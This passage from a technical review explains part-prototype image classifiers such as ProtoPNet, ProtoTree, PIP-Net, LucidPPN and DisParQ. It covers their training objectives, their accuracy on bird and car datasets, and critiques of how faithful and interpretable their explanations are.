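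Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow. Its best match with a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head has a similarity of 3.954, compared with 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, these correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Each patch has 128 features, so the two vectors differ by about 0.012 per feature in the first match and about 0.05 in the second. Both prototypes are close to the photograph in latent space, but the logarithm turns the small difference between their distances into a large difference in similarity.

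Suppose these were the only two prototypes and the only two classes. The weight between a prototype and its own class starts at 1, and the weight between a prototype and any other class starts at −0.5. Training later pushes the negative weights towards zero.

| Weights | Clay-coloured sparrow | Brewer's sparrow | Probability of clay-coloured sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −0.5 | 3.954 − 0.724 = 3.230 | 1.447 − 1.977 = −0.530 | 0.98 |
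| 1 and 0 | 3.954 | 1.447 | 0.92 |

The softmax undoes the logarithm, so a match with a weight of 1 multiplies the odds of its class by about $1+1/d^2$. The factor is 52 for the clay-coloured sparrow's head and 4.3 for the Brewer's sparrow's head. In the full network, the other nine prototypes of each class add their own terms. For a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues show a similarity of 6.499 for the head and 4.392 for the wing. The woodpecker's head alone provides more evidence than four matches as weak as the one for the Brewer's sparrow.

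### Training in three stages

In the first stage, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together while the last layer stays fixed. No one has to label any parts. The objective adds two terms to the usual classification loss:

$$\text{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p\,\in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\lVert z-p\rVert^2,\qquad \text{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p\,\notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\lVert z-p\rVert^2$$

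Here $n$ is the number of training images, $z$ runs over the latent patches of image $i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for its class. The cluster loss, Clst, pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of its own class. The separation loss, Sep, pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other classes. If the smallest squared distance between any patch of a cardinal photograph and a prototype is 0.1 for cardinal prototypes and 0.4 for those of other species, the image contributes 0.1 to Clst and −0.4 to Sep. Lowering either number reduces the training loss.

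The separation loss is meant to make prototypes distinctive. A cardinal prototype that represented a plain red wing would also match summer tanagers, and the loss would penalise it. Training can reduce this penalty by moving the prototype to a more distinctive part, such as the black face. But training also changes the backbone, which can learn to place two wings that look alike to people far apart in latent space.

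In the second stage, projection, the network replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from any training image of the same class. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, so the nearest patch comes from about 1,470 candidates. To show the prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge its similarity map on the source photograph and draw the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of pixels, which is about 2,500 pixels, or the area of a 50-by-50 square.

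The third stage fits only the last layer. It penalises the size of the weights between prototypes and classes other than their own, which pushes those weights towards zero. Chen and colleagues added this penalty to avoid explanations such as "this is a cardinal because it doesn't look like a tanager". Fitting the last layer is a convex problem, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The three stages can be repeated.

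Chen and colleagues then examined which prototypes and image patches lay closest to each other in latent space. The three prototypes nearest to a test photograph of a cardinal were all cardinal heads, and each matched the head in the photograph. Across the whole dataset, the patches nearest to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those nearest to another were yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. Some prototypes had nearest patches from several classes. These prototypes usually showed background, and the researchers could remove them automatically.

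### The projection theorem

Projection could damage a trained network, since it moves all 2,000 prototypes at once. Chen and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it doesn't change a correct prediction. For a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the theorem assumes that:

- the patch of the test image nearest to each prototype is the same before and after projection;
- each prototype moves only a small fraction of its distance from that patch (with $\delta=0.5$, at most 22% for prototypes of the correct class and just under 18% for the others);
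- each prototype of the correct class was already close to its nearest patch, within 0.71 for $\delta=0.5$;
- every class has the same number of prototypes, $m'$;
- the last layer's weights are exactly 1 for a prototype's own class and 0 for all others.

Projection can then lower the correct class's score, or raise any other class's score, by at most:

$$\Delta_{\max}=m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

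The prediction is guaranteed to stay the same if the top two scores were at least $2\Delta_{\max}$ apart. With 10 prototypes per class, $\Delta_{\max}$ lies between 6.9 and 8.1, so the gap must be at least 13.9 even if the prototypes barely move. At that gap, the network gave the correct species about a million times the probability of the runner-up. Some photographs may meet this condition, since the gap would be 25 if all ten prototypes of each sparrow matched as the two heads did. Photographs with smaller gaps may keep their labels too, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

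The training procedure also doesn't fully meet the theorem's assumptions. At the first projection, the weights for other classes are still −0.5 instead of the assumed 0. Chen and colleagues rely on the cluster loss to keep the prototypes from moving far, but that loss only requires each image to be near one prototype of its class, so a prototype with no image nearby could move a long way. The theorem is only about predictions, so it doesn't guarantee that a prototype means anything to a person.

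### Accuracy on birds and cars

For the main comparison on CUB, Chen and colleagues cropped every photograph to the dataset's bounding box around the bird. They trained ordinary networks with the same backbones on the same crops. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Without prototypes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
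| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

Prototypes raised the accuracy of the older VGG networks and lowered that of the others by up to 3.5 percentage points. Adding the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%. Chen and colleagues argue that the combination is just as interpretable as a single network because it is still a sum of similarities, but a full explanation of one class then has 30 prototypes instead of 10.

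Cropping requires someone to draw a box around the bird before the network sees it. On full photographs, the VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 versions reached 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%, 4 to 6 points lower than on the crops. The three combined reached 80.8%. The best part-based network in Chen and colleagues' comparison, which highlighted parts without showing similar cases, reached 86.5% on full photographs.

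ProtoPNet was also tested on Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models. Its accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the ordinary networks' accuracy, and a combination of three ProtoPNets reached 91.4%, compared with 92.8% for the best network cited in the paper.

Other groups have had mixed results. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, report accuracies between 87.7% and 89.5% for single ProtoPNets on Stanford Cars. Xu-Darme, Chihani and colleagues (2023) used the published code with its default settings and got only 71.4% on cars with a ResNet-50. On cropped birds they got 75.1% with VGG-19, about 3 points below the original figure.

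Moffett, Willard and colleagues, who include two of ProtoPNet's original authors, acknowledge in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that prototypical-part networks are hard to train because they are very sensitive to their settings. They replace the squared distance with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. According to the paper's appendix (2026), this raised accuracy on CUB from 69.2% to 78.6% with DenseNet-161 and from 84.5% to 86.5% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on wildlife photographs. They also note there that the original, longer training schedule probably helped the squared distance, so the comparison may somewhat understate its accuracy. Nobody can now repeat the car experiment exactly, because the original Stanford Cars files are no longer available and the public copy contains labelling errors.

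### The case for building the explanation into the model

Chen and colleagues' main claim for ProtoPNet is that its explanations are part of the computation that classifies the image. The similarities shown to the user are the numbers that the last layer adds up. One can also search for the training patches that most strongly activate a filter in an ordinary CNN and call them prototypes, but the network doesn't use those patches in its computation, so the explanation may be wrong.

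Cynthia Rudin, who also co-wrote the ProtoPNet paper, gives the general argument for this design in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equal to the model, and we could use the explanation instead. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

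An explanation model could match every output of the original model and still be wrong about how the original works. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she studied, so a second model could use race to reproduce many of the predictions. The resulting explanation would be that someone was flagged for being black, although the first model never used race.

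Rudin objects instead that heatmaps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. Heatmaps for different classes can also look alike, as the guided backpropagation maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" did, but readers don't notice because publications usually show only the map for the correct label.

Rudin argues that accurate interpretable models should often exist, because finite data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy (the Rashomon set), and a large and varied enough set probably contains an interpretable one. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, a belief that leads many people to accept black boxes. For images, Rudin proposes defining interpretability by how people explain their judgements to each other, which is by pointing to parts, and presents ProtoPNet as a network that explains its classifications this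 way. Rudin writes, "These explanations are the actual computations of the model".

The argument about agreement works best against explanations that are substitute models. A heatmap isn't meant to replace the network, and it can be incomplete without being false. CAM's map, for example, averages exactly to the class score. The stronger objection is that heatmaps don't show how the network uses a region, and this applies even to the exact sums of B-cos networks.

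The claim about accuracy has weaker support for images. Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of meaningful variables, such as age and number of arrests, and the ResNet versions of ProtoPNet lost more than 3 points of accuracy. The Rashomon argument gives reason to think only that a good interpretable model exists. Rudin concedes that prototype networks are harder to train than ordinary ones, and the later replications support this.

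### The objection from latent space

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on such networks, lists three reasons people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple weighted sum, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but the third depends on what the backbone has learned.

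The backbone is still an ordinary CNN. A ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone has about 22 million parameters, by Huang and colleagues' count. The 2,000 prototypes and the last layer account for only about 3% of them. A user can check how the network adds up its similarity scores but not why it rates two patches as similar.

Suppose a prototype comes from a cardinal's crest, and the test photograph shows a cedar waxwing, which has a pointed crest too, but a brown one. Imagine two networks with only two features per patch. The first measures pointedness and fine texture, and the second measures pointedness and redness:

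| Network | Cardinal's crest | Waxwing's crest | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointedness, texture | (0.9, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.7) | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Pointedness, redness | (0.9, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.49 | 1.1 |

Both networks would show the user the same two pictures. The similarity differs because the networks' features measure different things, which the user can't see from the pictures. Even someone who could read the vectors would learn little from them, because the 128 features have no names.

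Chen and colleagues set aside the question of what individual units detect and claimed only that the network's reasoning resembles that of people. The claim is reasonable for the final sum, and a person who says that two crests look alike can't fully explain that perception either. But people can usually guess what another person means by "alike" because they share a visual system, and they have no such basis for guessing what a network's features measure. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That… Does it?*, found that closeness in latent space doesn't always match visible likeness, and *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) argues that the network often compares more of the image than the highlighted patch.

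### Colour, shape or texture

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, tried to find out which visual properties a match depends on by changing them one at a time in a photograph. They shifted the hues, reduced the saturation or contrast, distorted shapes by displacing pixels along a wave, and smoothed away texture with a noise-removal filter. A property's importance for a match is the resulting drop in similarity at the same location. If a similarity of 4.0 falls to 2.5 when the hue is changed and to 3.8 when the shape is distorted, hue scores 1.5 and shape 0.2.

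To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average these drops over all the training images, weighting each by its original similarity $g_k$. With $\hat g_k$ for the similarity after the change:

$$\phi=\frac{\sum_k (g_k-\hat g_k)\,g_k}{\sum_k g_k}$$

The weighting prevents images that lack the part from diluting the result. Suppose the hue change has no effect on a second image, whose similarity was only 0.5. The plain average of 1.5 and 0 is 0.75, but the weighted average is 1.33.

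They trained a ProtoPNet with a DenseNet-121 backbone on cropped CUB images. It reached 78.3% accuracy, against 80.2% in the original paper, and they could not explain the difference. Several of its prototypes were misleading. One showed webbed feet, but hue mattered much more than shape, and the best matches among other species were birds with red feet. Another showed a red eye, but its hue score was fairly low, and the best matches had dark and light stripes around the eye. A user who saw only the patches would probably have misunderstood both. For the white pelican, prototypes that looked almost the same depended on different properties, one mainly on shape and contrast and another on texture.

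Nauta and colleagues also found that 63 of the 9,000 possible pairs of prototypes from the same class were identical, so the network was counting the same match twice. Another 93 pairs were nearly identical, and most of these had similar importance scores.

The checks against other species make the individual examples fairly convincing, but the general scores need more caution. Nauta and colleagues set the strength of each change so that all five moved the latent features by the same average amount. The scores can therefore be used to compare how sensitive two prototypes are to hue, but not to tell which property matters most overall, because if the network as a whole had largely ignored hue, the procedure would have used a stronger hue change. The changes also overlap, since smoothing texture can blur shape, as the researchers acknowledge. They report that the scores did not differ significantly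 between training and test images, but the tiny p-values they give would normally indicate a significant difference. The method is also a post-hoc explanation, which ProtoPNet was supposed to make unnecessary.

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) instead builds the distinction into the model. One branch receives a greyscale photograph, so it can use only shape, texture and brightness. The other receives a shrunken colour image and processes each pixel separately, so it can use only colour. Each branch scores every location between 0 and 1 for each part of each class, and the model multiplies the two scores. A waxwing's crest might score 0.9 against a cardinal's for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour. The product is 0.18, and the user can see from the separate scores that colour lowered it.

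LucidPPN reached 81.5% accuracy on CUB and 91.6% on Stanford Cars. Colour added 1.4 points to the greyscale branch's accuracy on birds and nothing on cars, which is plausible because the same car model comes in many colours. When Pach and colleagues randomly rotated the hues of the bird photographs, LucidPPN's accuracy fell from 81.9% to 71.7%, while the accuracy of PIP-Net, another part-based network, fell from 83.9% to 53.0%. The greyscale branch stayed at 80.3% because the rotation preserved brightness.

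In one test, 60 people tried to work out which of two classes a model had chosen, half using explanations from LucidPPN and half using explanations from PIP-Net. They were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net, where guessing would give 50%. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), so separating colour may help, but participants using LucidPPN were still wrong about a third of the time. LucidPPN's explanations also don't show whether a match in the greyscale branch came from the shape of a bill or the texture of the feathers around it.

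## ProtoTree, PIP-Net and DisParQ: parts shared between classes

ProtoPNet uses 2,000 prototypes to tell 200 bird species apart, ten for each species. Checking a single prediction in full means going through 2,000 comparisons, many of them nearly the same. Elhadri and colleagues attribute this redundancy to the fixed number of prototypes per class, since some parts are shared by a group of species and distinguish it from another group. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler, which are both mainly yellow. ProtoPNet can't use one yellow-feather prototype for both species, so later models let classes share prototypes.

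### ProtoTree: prototypes in a decision tree

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, placed the prototypes in a binary tree. Each internal node of a ProtoTree holds one prototype, and each leaf holds a probability for every class. At a node with prototype $p$, the network finds the nearest latent patch $z^*$ in the photograph and computes the probability of going right:

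$$P(\text{right})=\exp(-\lVert z^*-p\rVert)$$

An exact match gives a probability of 1, and a distance of 0.7 gives about 0.5. During training the tree is soft, meaning that every image takes both branches at every node, weighted by these probabilities. The probability $\pi_\ell$ of reaching leaf $\ell$ is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the prediction averages the class distributions $\sigma(c_\ell)$ of all the leaves:

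$$\hat y=\sum_\ell \pi_\ell\,\sigma(c_\ell)$$

One of the paper's examples is a scarlet tanager, which the tree identifies by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. With invented distances, the three steps might look like this:

| Prototype at the node | Distance to nearest patch | Probability of going right | Turn | Probability of that turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
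| Red chest | 0.11 | 0.90 | right | 0.90 |
| Black wing | 0.22 | 0.80 | right | 0.80 |
| Black stripe near the eye | 2.30 | 0.10 | left | 0.90 |

The photograph reaches the scarlet tanager leaf with probability $0.9\times0.8\times0.9=0.648$. Of the remaining probability, 0.18 goes to birds with a red chest but no black wing, such as the summer tanager, 0.072 to birds with a red chest, a black wing and an eye stripe, such as the vermilion flycatcher, and 0.1 to everything without a red chest. The three named species share the red-chest prototype.

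Training needs only the ordinary classification loss. Gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes, but it gave worse results for the leaves, so Nauta and colleagues update those with a counting rule. Each training photograph increases a leaf's weight for the photographed species by the fraction of that species' predicted probability that came from the leaf. If the tree gives a photograph of a scarlet tanager a probability of 0.60 for the correct species, and 0.54 of that came from one leaf, the leaf's weight for scarlet tanagers grows by 0.9.

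A tree of height $h$ starts with $2^h-1$ prototypes, or 511 at the height of 9 used on CUB. By the end of training, most leaves either put nearly all their probability on one species or spread it almost evenly over all 200. Nauta and colleagues removed every leaf whose most likely species had a probability of 0.01 or less (an even spread would give 0.005), along with any nodes that no longer led to a leaf. This left 202 prototypes and didn't noticeably change the accuracy of 82.2%. On Stanford Cars, a tree of height 11 shrank from 2,047 prototypes to 195. Replacing each prototype with its nearest training patch, as ProtoPNet does, also made almost no difference to accuracy. The prototypes already lay within about 0.002 of a real patch on average, because an image goes right with near certainty only if the distance between the prototype and the image's nearest patch is close to zero.

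A soft tree is still hard to follow, since every leaf contributes to every prediction. Nauta and colleagues therefore tried using only the most probable leaf at test time, which gave the same prediction as the soft tree on 99.9% of test images. Taking the more probable branch at each node gave the same prediction on 98.7%. The two methods can choose different leaves when a close decision near the top of the tree is followed by more close decisions below. In both cases the explanation is a single path with 8.3 prototypes on average and never more than 9. If the prediction is wrong, the user can look for the node where the image was sent down the wrong branch.

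ProtoTree reached 82.2% accuracy on CUB, against 79.2% for ProtoPNet, but it used a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs of plants and animals, while ProtoPNet used a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. With a backbone similar to ProtoTree's, Moffett and colleagues' ProtoPNet reached 84.5% even with the squared distance. On cars, where both backbones were pretrained on ImageNet, ProtoTree scored 86.6% and ProtoPNet 86.1%. ProtoTree's real advantage is its smaller explanations. Averaging five trees raised accuracy on CUB to 87.2%, but a user then has up to 45 prototypes to follow.

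Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a path with only left turns produces an explanation consisting only of missing parts. The tree might classify a bird as a sparrow because it has no red feathers, no long beak and no wide wings, which is also true of many other species. Nauta and colleagues consider absences an advantage, because they reduce the number of prototypes needed, and compare the tree to the game "Guess Who?". Elimination can identify a species, but the objection seems fair for explanations of a single photograph, because a missing part has no matching patch that the user could compare with the prototype.

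The prototypes near the root are also sometimes unclear, probably because a single patch must divide all 200 species into two groups. Other prototypes show background. One tree separated the gray catbird from the black tern using a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs were usually surrounded by sky or water. The explanation was useful here because it revealed a bias that an accuracy figure would not have shown.

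### Sharing without a tree

Rymarczyk and colleagues' ProtoPool keeps ProtoPNet's weighted sum, so it never uses the absence of a prototype as evidence. Each class has up to ten slots, and training gradually assigns each slot one prototype from a shared pool. ProtoPool also subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the image from its highest similarity, so a prototype that matches everywhere, such as one for plain sky, contributes little. With 202 prototypes and the same kind of backbone as ProtoTree, it reached 85.5% accuracy on CUB.

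Two other variants, TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet, kept separate prototypes for each class. TesNet made prototypes perpendicular to one another, which prevents duplicates, and Deformable ProtoPNet let the pieces of a prototype move so that it can follow a flexible body (summarised in *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026).

### PIP-Net: learning parts before classes

A binary tree has one more leaf than internal nodes, so the pruned ProtoTree has about 203 leaves for 200 species, and most species can have only one. This is awkward for the scarlet tanager, whose males are red and females yellow-green. If both are to reach the same leaf, moving a red chest and a yellow-green one close together in latent space can reduce the training loss, even though they look quite different to people.

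*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the general problem with a toy example. Two cartoon children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad if it contains neither. Existing models train images of the same class to have the same prototypes, so they could learn a single prototype that matches both the sun and the dog, whereas a person would want a separate prototype for each. The risk is greatest in models designed to have few prototypes.

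PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it sees any class labels. Each channel of the last feature map is a prototype, with no separate prototype vectors, so ConvNeXt-Tiny has 768 prototypes and ResNet-50 has 2,048. A softmax across the channels makes the values at each location add up to 1, so they can be read as the probabilities that the patch there belongs to each prototype. Nauta and colleagues also reduced the strides in the last layers, which enlarged the usual 7 by 7 grid to 26 by 26 or 28 by 28.

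For pretraining, they alter each photograph in two different ways that still look alike to a person. The alignment loss rewards the network for assigning both versions of a patch, $z'$ and $z''$, to the same prototype:

$$\mathcal L_A=-\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\big(z'_{h,w}\cdot z''_{h,w}\big)$$

Here $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid. If one version of a crest is 90% prototype 1 and 10% prototype 2, and the other is 80% and 20%, the dot product is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. Two identical 50–50 splits give a higher loss, 0.69, because their dot product is 0.5. The loss reaches zero only when both versions belong entirely to the same prototype.

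The network could also reach zero by assigning every patch of every photograph to the same prototype. Earlier work on whole images prevented this with a uniformity loss, which spreads the feature vectors out evenly. PIP-Net has a simpler substitute, which requires every prototype to occur somewhere in each batch of training images:

$$\mathcal L_T=-\frac1D\sum_{d}\log\Big(\tanh\Big(\sum_b p_{b,d}\Big)+\varepsilon\Big)$$

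$D$ is the number of prototypes, and $p_{b,d}$ is the highest value of prototype $d$ anywhere in image $b$. A prototype whose values add up to 0.01 over the batch contributes 4.6 to the sum, while totals of 1 and 3 contribute 0.27 and 0.005. Beyond that the term is nearly flat, so a common pattern such as sky can occur often without penalty.

Neither loss compares one bird with another. The alignment loss trains the network to represent a crest the same way after a change of crop or brightness, but it doesn't train the network to represent the crests of two cardinals alike. That similarity has to come from the pretrained backbone, the limited number of prototypes and the later training on labels. The result also depends on which alterations the designers choose, since these define what counts as "the same".

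### The scoring sheet

After ten rounds of pretraining, PIP-Net trains for another 60 with class labels while keeping both losses. The final layer adds up the prototypes found in the image, each multiplied by a weight for the class. No weight may be negative, so a missing part never counts as evidence. Suppose the network finds a crest (0.9), a black face (0.8) and a red wing (1.0):

| Prototype | Present | Weight for cardinal | Weight for summer tanager |
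|---|---|---|---|
| Crest | 0.9 | 5 | 0 |
| Black face | 0.8 | 4 | 0 |
| Red wing | 1.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Score | | 9.7 | 3.0 |

The sheet is short only if most weights are zero, and ordinary training doesn't achieve this. For three classes with scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, the softmax already gives the second class a probability of 0.98, so further training does little to remove irrelevant weights from the other two. During training, PIP-Net therefore replaces each score $s$ with $\log(s^2+1)$. The softmax undoes the logarithm, which makes each probability proportional to $s^2+1$. The second class now gets only 0.85, so reducing the other two scores still lowers the loss noticeably. On CUB, more than 99% of the weights were zero after training.

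A score of zero stays zero under this formula. At test time PIP-Net reports the scores without a softmax, so they don't have to add up to a fixed total. A photograph of a cat and a dog can score highly for both classes, and a photograph with no familiar parts scores close to zero for every class. Nauta and colleagues describe this second result as "I haven't seen this before".

They tested this abstention with thresholds set so that each network accepted 95% of the images of its own subject. The bird network wrongly accepted 8.1% of cat and dog photographs and 1.1% of car photographs, and the pet network wrongly accepted 12.9% of bird photographs. These results are good, but the test was easy, because a birdwatcher would more often need the network to abstain on a bird species missing from its training data, which would have many familiar parts.

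The next table compares the models' sizes and accuracies, using figures that Nauta and colleagues collected. "Per prediction" is the number of prototypes involved in one CUB prediction.

| Model | Prototypes (CUB) | Per prediction | CUB accuracy (%) | Cars accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 2,000 | 79.2 | 86.1 |
| ProtoTree | 202 | 8.3 | 82.2 | 86.6 |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 202 | 85.5 | 88.9 |
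| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | 731 | 12 | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 495 | 10 | 84.3 | 88.2 |

PIP-Net has more prototypes than ProtoTree or ProtoPool, but few of them appear in any one photograph, and only four or five count towards the predicted species. The comparison in the column slightly favours PIP-Net, because it leaves out PIP-Net's prototypes with a presence of 0.1 or less but counts all of ProtoPNet's and ProtoPool's, however weak the match. The scoring sheet reduces accuracy somewhat. Janusz and colleagues list 88.4% on CUB for an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny, 4.1 points more than PIP-Net.

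PIP-Net detects whether a part is present but not how many times it appears, so it can't distinguish classes that differ only in how many of a part they have. Because it also drops ProtoPNet's projection step, its prototypes are not copies of real patches, and users have to work out what a prototype means from the ten or so training patches that activate it most.

### DisParQ: parts from a frozen vision transformer

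ProtoQuant, by Janusz and colleagues, keeps the backbone frozen, whereas all the models above retrain it for each new task. ProtoQuant learns a fixed list of typical patch vectors from the backbone's features, without labels, and then trains a scoring sheet like PIP-Net's on top.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) goes further in the same direction. It also replaces the CNN with a vision transformer. The standard backbone is DINOv2, which was trained on photographs without labels or captions. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, here 14 by 14 pixels, and in every layer each square can take in information from all the others. DisParQ combines the features from the last four layers and enlarges the feature grid from 16 by 16 to 32 by 32, using the photograph to locate edges.

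It then describes the image with concepts from a shared bank of 1,024 prototypes. At location $u$, with features $z_u$, the prototypes $w_n$ compete through a softmax, and the average over the $HW$ locations gives each prototype a score for the whole image:

$$A_{n,u}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert z_u-w_n\rVert^2)}{\sum_m\exp(-\lVert z_u-w_m\rVert^2)},\qquad \chi_n=\frac1{HW}\sum_u A_{n,u}$$

After an adjustment that stops a few prototypes from dominating the bank, DisParQ keeps the 16 concepts with the highest scores. It then assigns each location to the concept that fits best, so the concepts don't overlap on the resulting map. For example, if the squared distances from one location to the prototypes for crest, wing and leaves are 1, 3 and 4, the softmax gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the location is assigned to the crest.

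A cardinal's red crest and a cedar waxwing's brown one could both have the concept "crest", so the concept alone wouldn't tell the birds apart. DisParQ therefore adds an attribute for how the part looks in the image, which would differ between the two crests. It averages the features over the crest region, scales this average and the crest prototype to length 1, subtracts the prototype from the average, and stores the difference as a code of 16 numbers, each from 0 to 63.

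The decoder, a small transformer, must reproduce DINOv2's summary vector for the whole image from only the concepts, their locations and their codes. This description takes up 5,792 bits, less than a kilobyte. If the reproduction is good, the description has kept most of the information the backbone extracted from the image. Class labels are used only afterwards, to train a linear classifier on the reproduced vector.

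### How much do the parts explain?

DisParQ loses little accuracy compared with its DINOv2 backbone. With a linear classifier, it reached 83.2% on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2. On CUB it reached 89.4% against 90.4%, and on Stanford Cars 91.0% against 93.2%. These scores are well above those of earlier part-based models, but the backbone accounts for most of the difference. When Pardyl and colleagues put PIP-Net on the same frozen DINOv2 and trained it with labels, its features gave 88.9% accuracy on CUB and 91.4% on Stanford Cars.

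Much of the accuracy also depends on the attribute codes. On PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs with outlined parts, removing the attributes from a version of the trained model lowered accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, from 89.0% to about 77%. The prediction therefore depends on more than which parts are present and where. The codes have no names, so a user can only get an idea of what one means by looking at other images with similar codes.

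The codes may also describe more than the part they belong to. For the beak of an evening grosbeak, the four beaks with the most similar attributes all came from evening grosbeaks. The code may capture the bird's heavy, pale bill, but it could also partly record the colour of the body, because each region's features in a transformer contain information from the rest of the image. Pardyl and colleagues acknowledge that information from outside a region can enter its features, and that the concept map therefore doesn't show which pixels caused a prediction.

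Another of their experiments shows that accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of the parts. When they allowed only 4 concepts per image instead of 16, accuracy on PartImageNet rose by half a percentage point, even though the overlap between the concept regions and the outlined parts fell from 35.9% to 20.6%.

DisParQ also drops the simple sum used by ProtoPNet and PIP-Net. Its decoder can use how parts are arranged, which a sum can't, but the class score has no separate terms to show the user. To explain a prediction, Pardyl and colleagues delete one concept at a time, run the decoder again and record how far the class score falls. In 25 examples, the four most important concepts accounted for between 56% and 100% of the total fall. For a blue jay, the head and wing together made up 81%. This is a version of the old occlusion test, with parts in place of grey squares. It measures the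 effect of removing each part from the description, but it doesn't show the model's own calculation as the terms of a sum would.

### The study with 120 participants

Pardyl and colleagues compared DisParQ's concepts with those of PIP-Net and CFM, a concept dictionary built on a model trained with text. They recruited 120 people online, and each answered 42 questions about these concepts without knowing which method each came from. In half of the questions, people looked at the patches that best matched a concept and rated from 1 to 5 how consistently the patches showed the same visual feature. DisParQ got the highest ratings overall, with its biggest lead on birds. On PartImageNet, all three methods got similarly low ratings.

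In the other half, people saw a concept's patches beside a new image with four marked regions, and chose the region where the model had detected that concept, or "none of the above". Guessing among the four regions would give 25% accuracy.

| Method | All (%) | CUB (%) | Cars (%) | PartImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.1 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.3 |
| PIP-Net | 60.1 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
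| CFM | 51.5 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 48.6 |

(The paper's main text gives CFM's overall score as 53%.) DisParQ's overall lead is statistically significant, but on CUB it was level with PIP-Net, a 2023 model. People rated DisParQ's bird concepts as more consistent but were not noticeably better at finding them.

The study had many participants, but its consistency ratings for birds covered only seven concepts per method. The significance tests compare participants, so they don't show how much the result would change with seven different concepts. The questions also covered only the concepts, not the attributes. Someone who correctly matches a "head" concept to a bird's head still doesn't know which features of that head indicated a cardinal.

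### The state of part-prototype models

Elhadri and colleagues began with 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet and kept the 53 from leading venues that present, apply or evaluate part-prototype models. Of these, 42 are about images. The number of papers per year rose until 2023, then fell in 2024 and 2025. Elhadri and colleagues suggest that research may have stalled because the open problems are hard and there is no clear direction. They also give simpler explanations for the fall. Four of the five surveys in their collection appeared in 2023, which raised the peak, and their search missed any paper that didn't cite ProtoPNet or whose venue was recorded wrongly.

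The fall is therefore weak evidence of a decline, and ProtoQuant and DisParQ both appeared after the period the survey covers. The problems the survey lists are better grounds for concern. Nobody knows how to find the right number of prototypes, since a small set is easier to read but a larger one lets each prototype be more specific. Two training runs of the same model can produce different prototypes and so different explanations. The trained models are also often slower than ordinary networks. Elhadri and colleagues conclude that people are still less likely to use these models than black boxes.

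DisParQ's results suggest that a frozen, general-purpose backbone can remove most of the accuracy penalty. They don't show how many parts a description should have, because DisParQ uses 16 for every image, whether it shows a snake or a bicycle, and some of those are assigned to the background. Researchers also have no agreed way to evaluate the explanations. Elhadri and colleagues note that many regard tests with domain experts on real tasks as the best method, but that few run them because of the cost.

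## Tests of whether a highlighted part is what the model used

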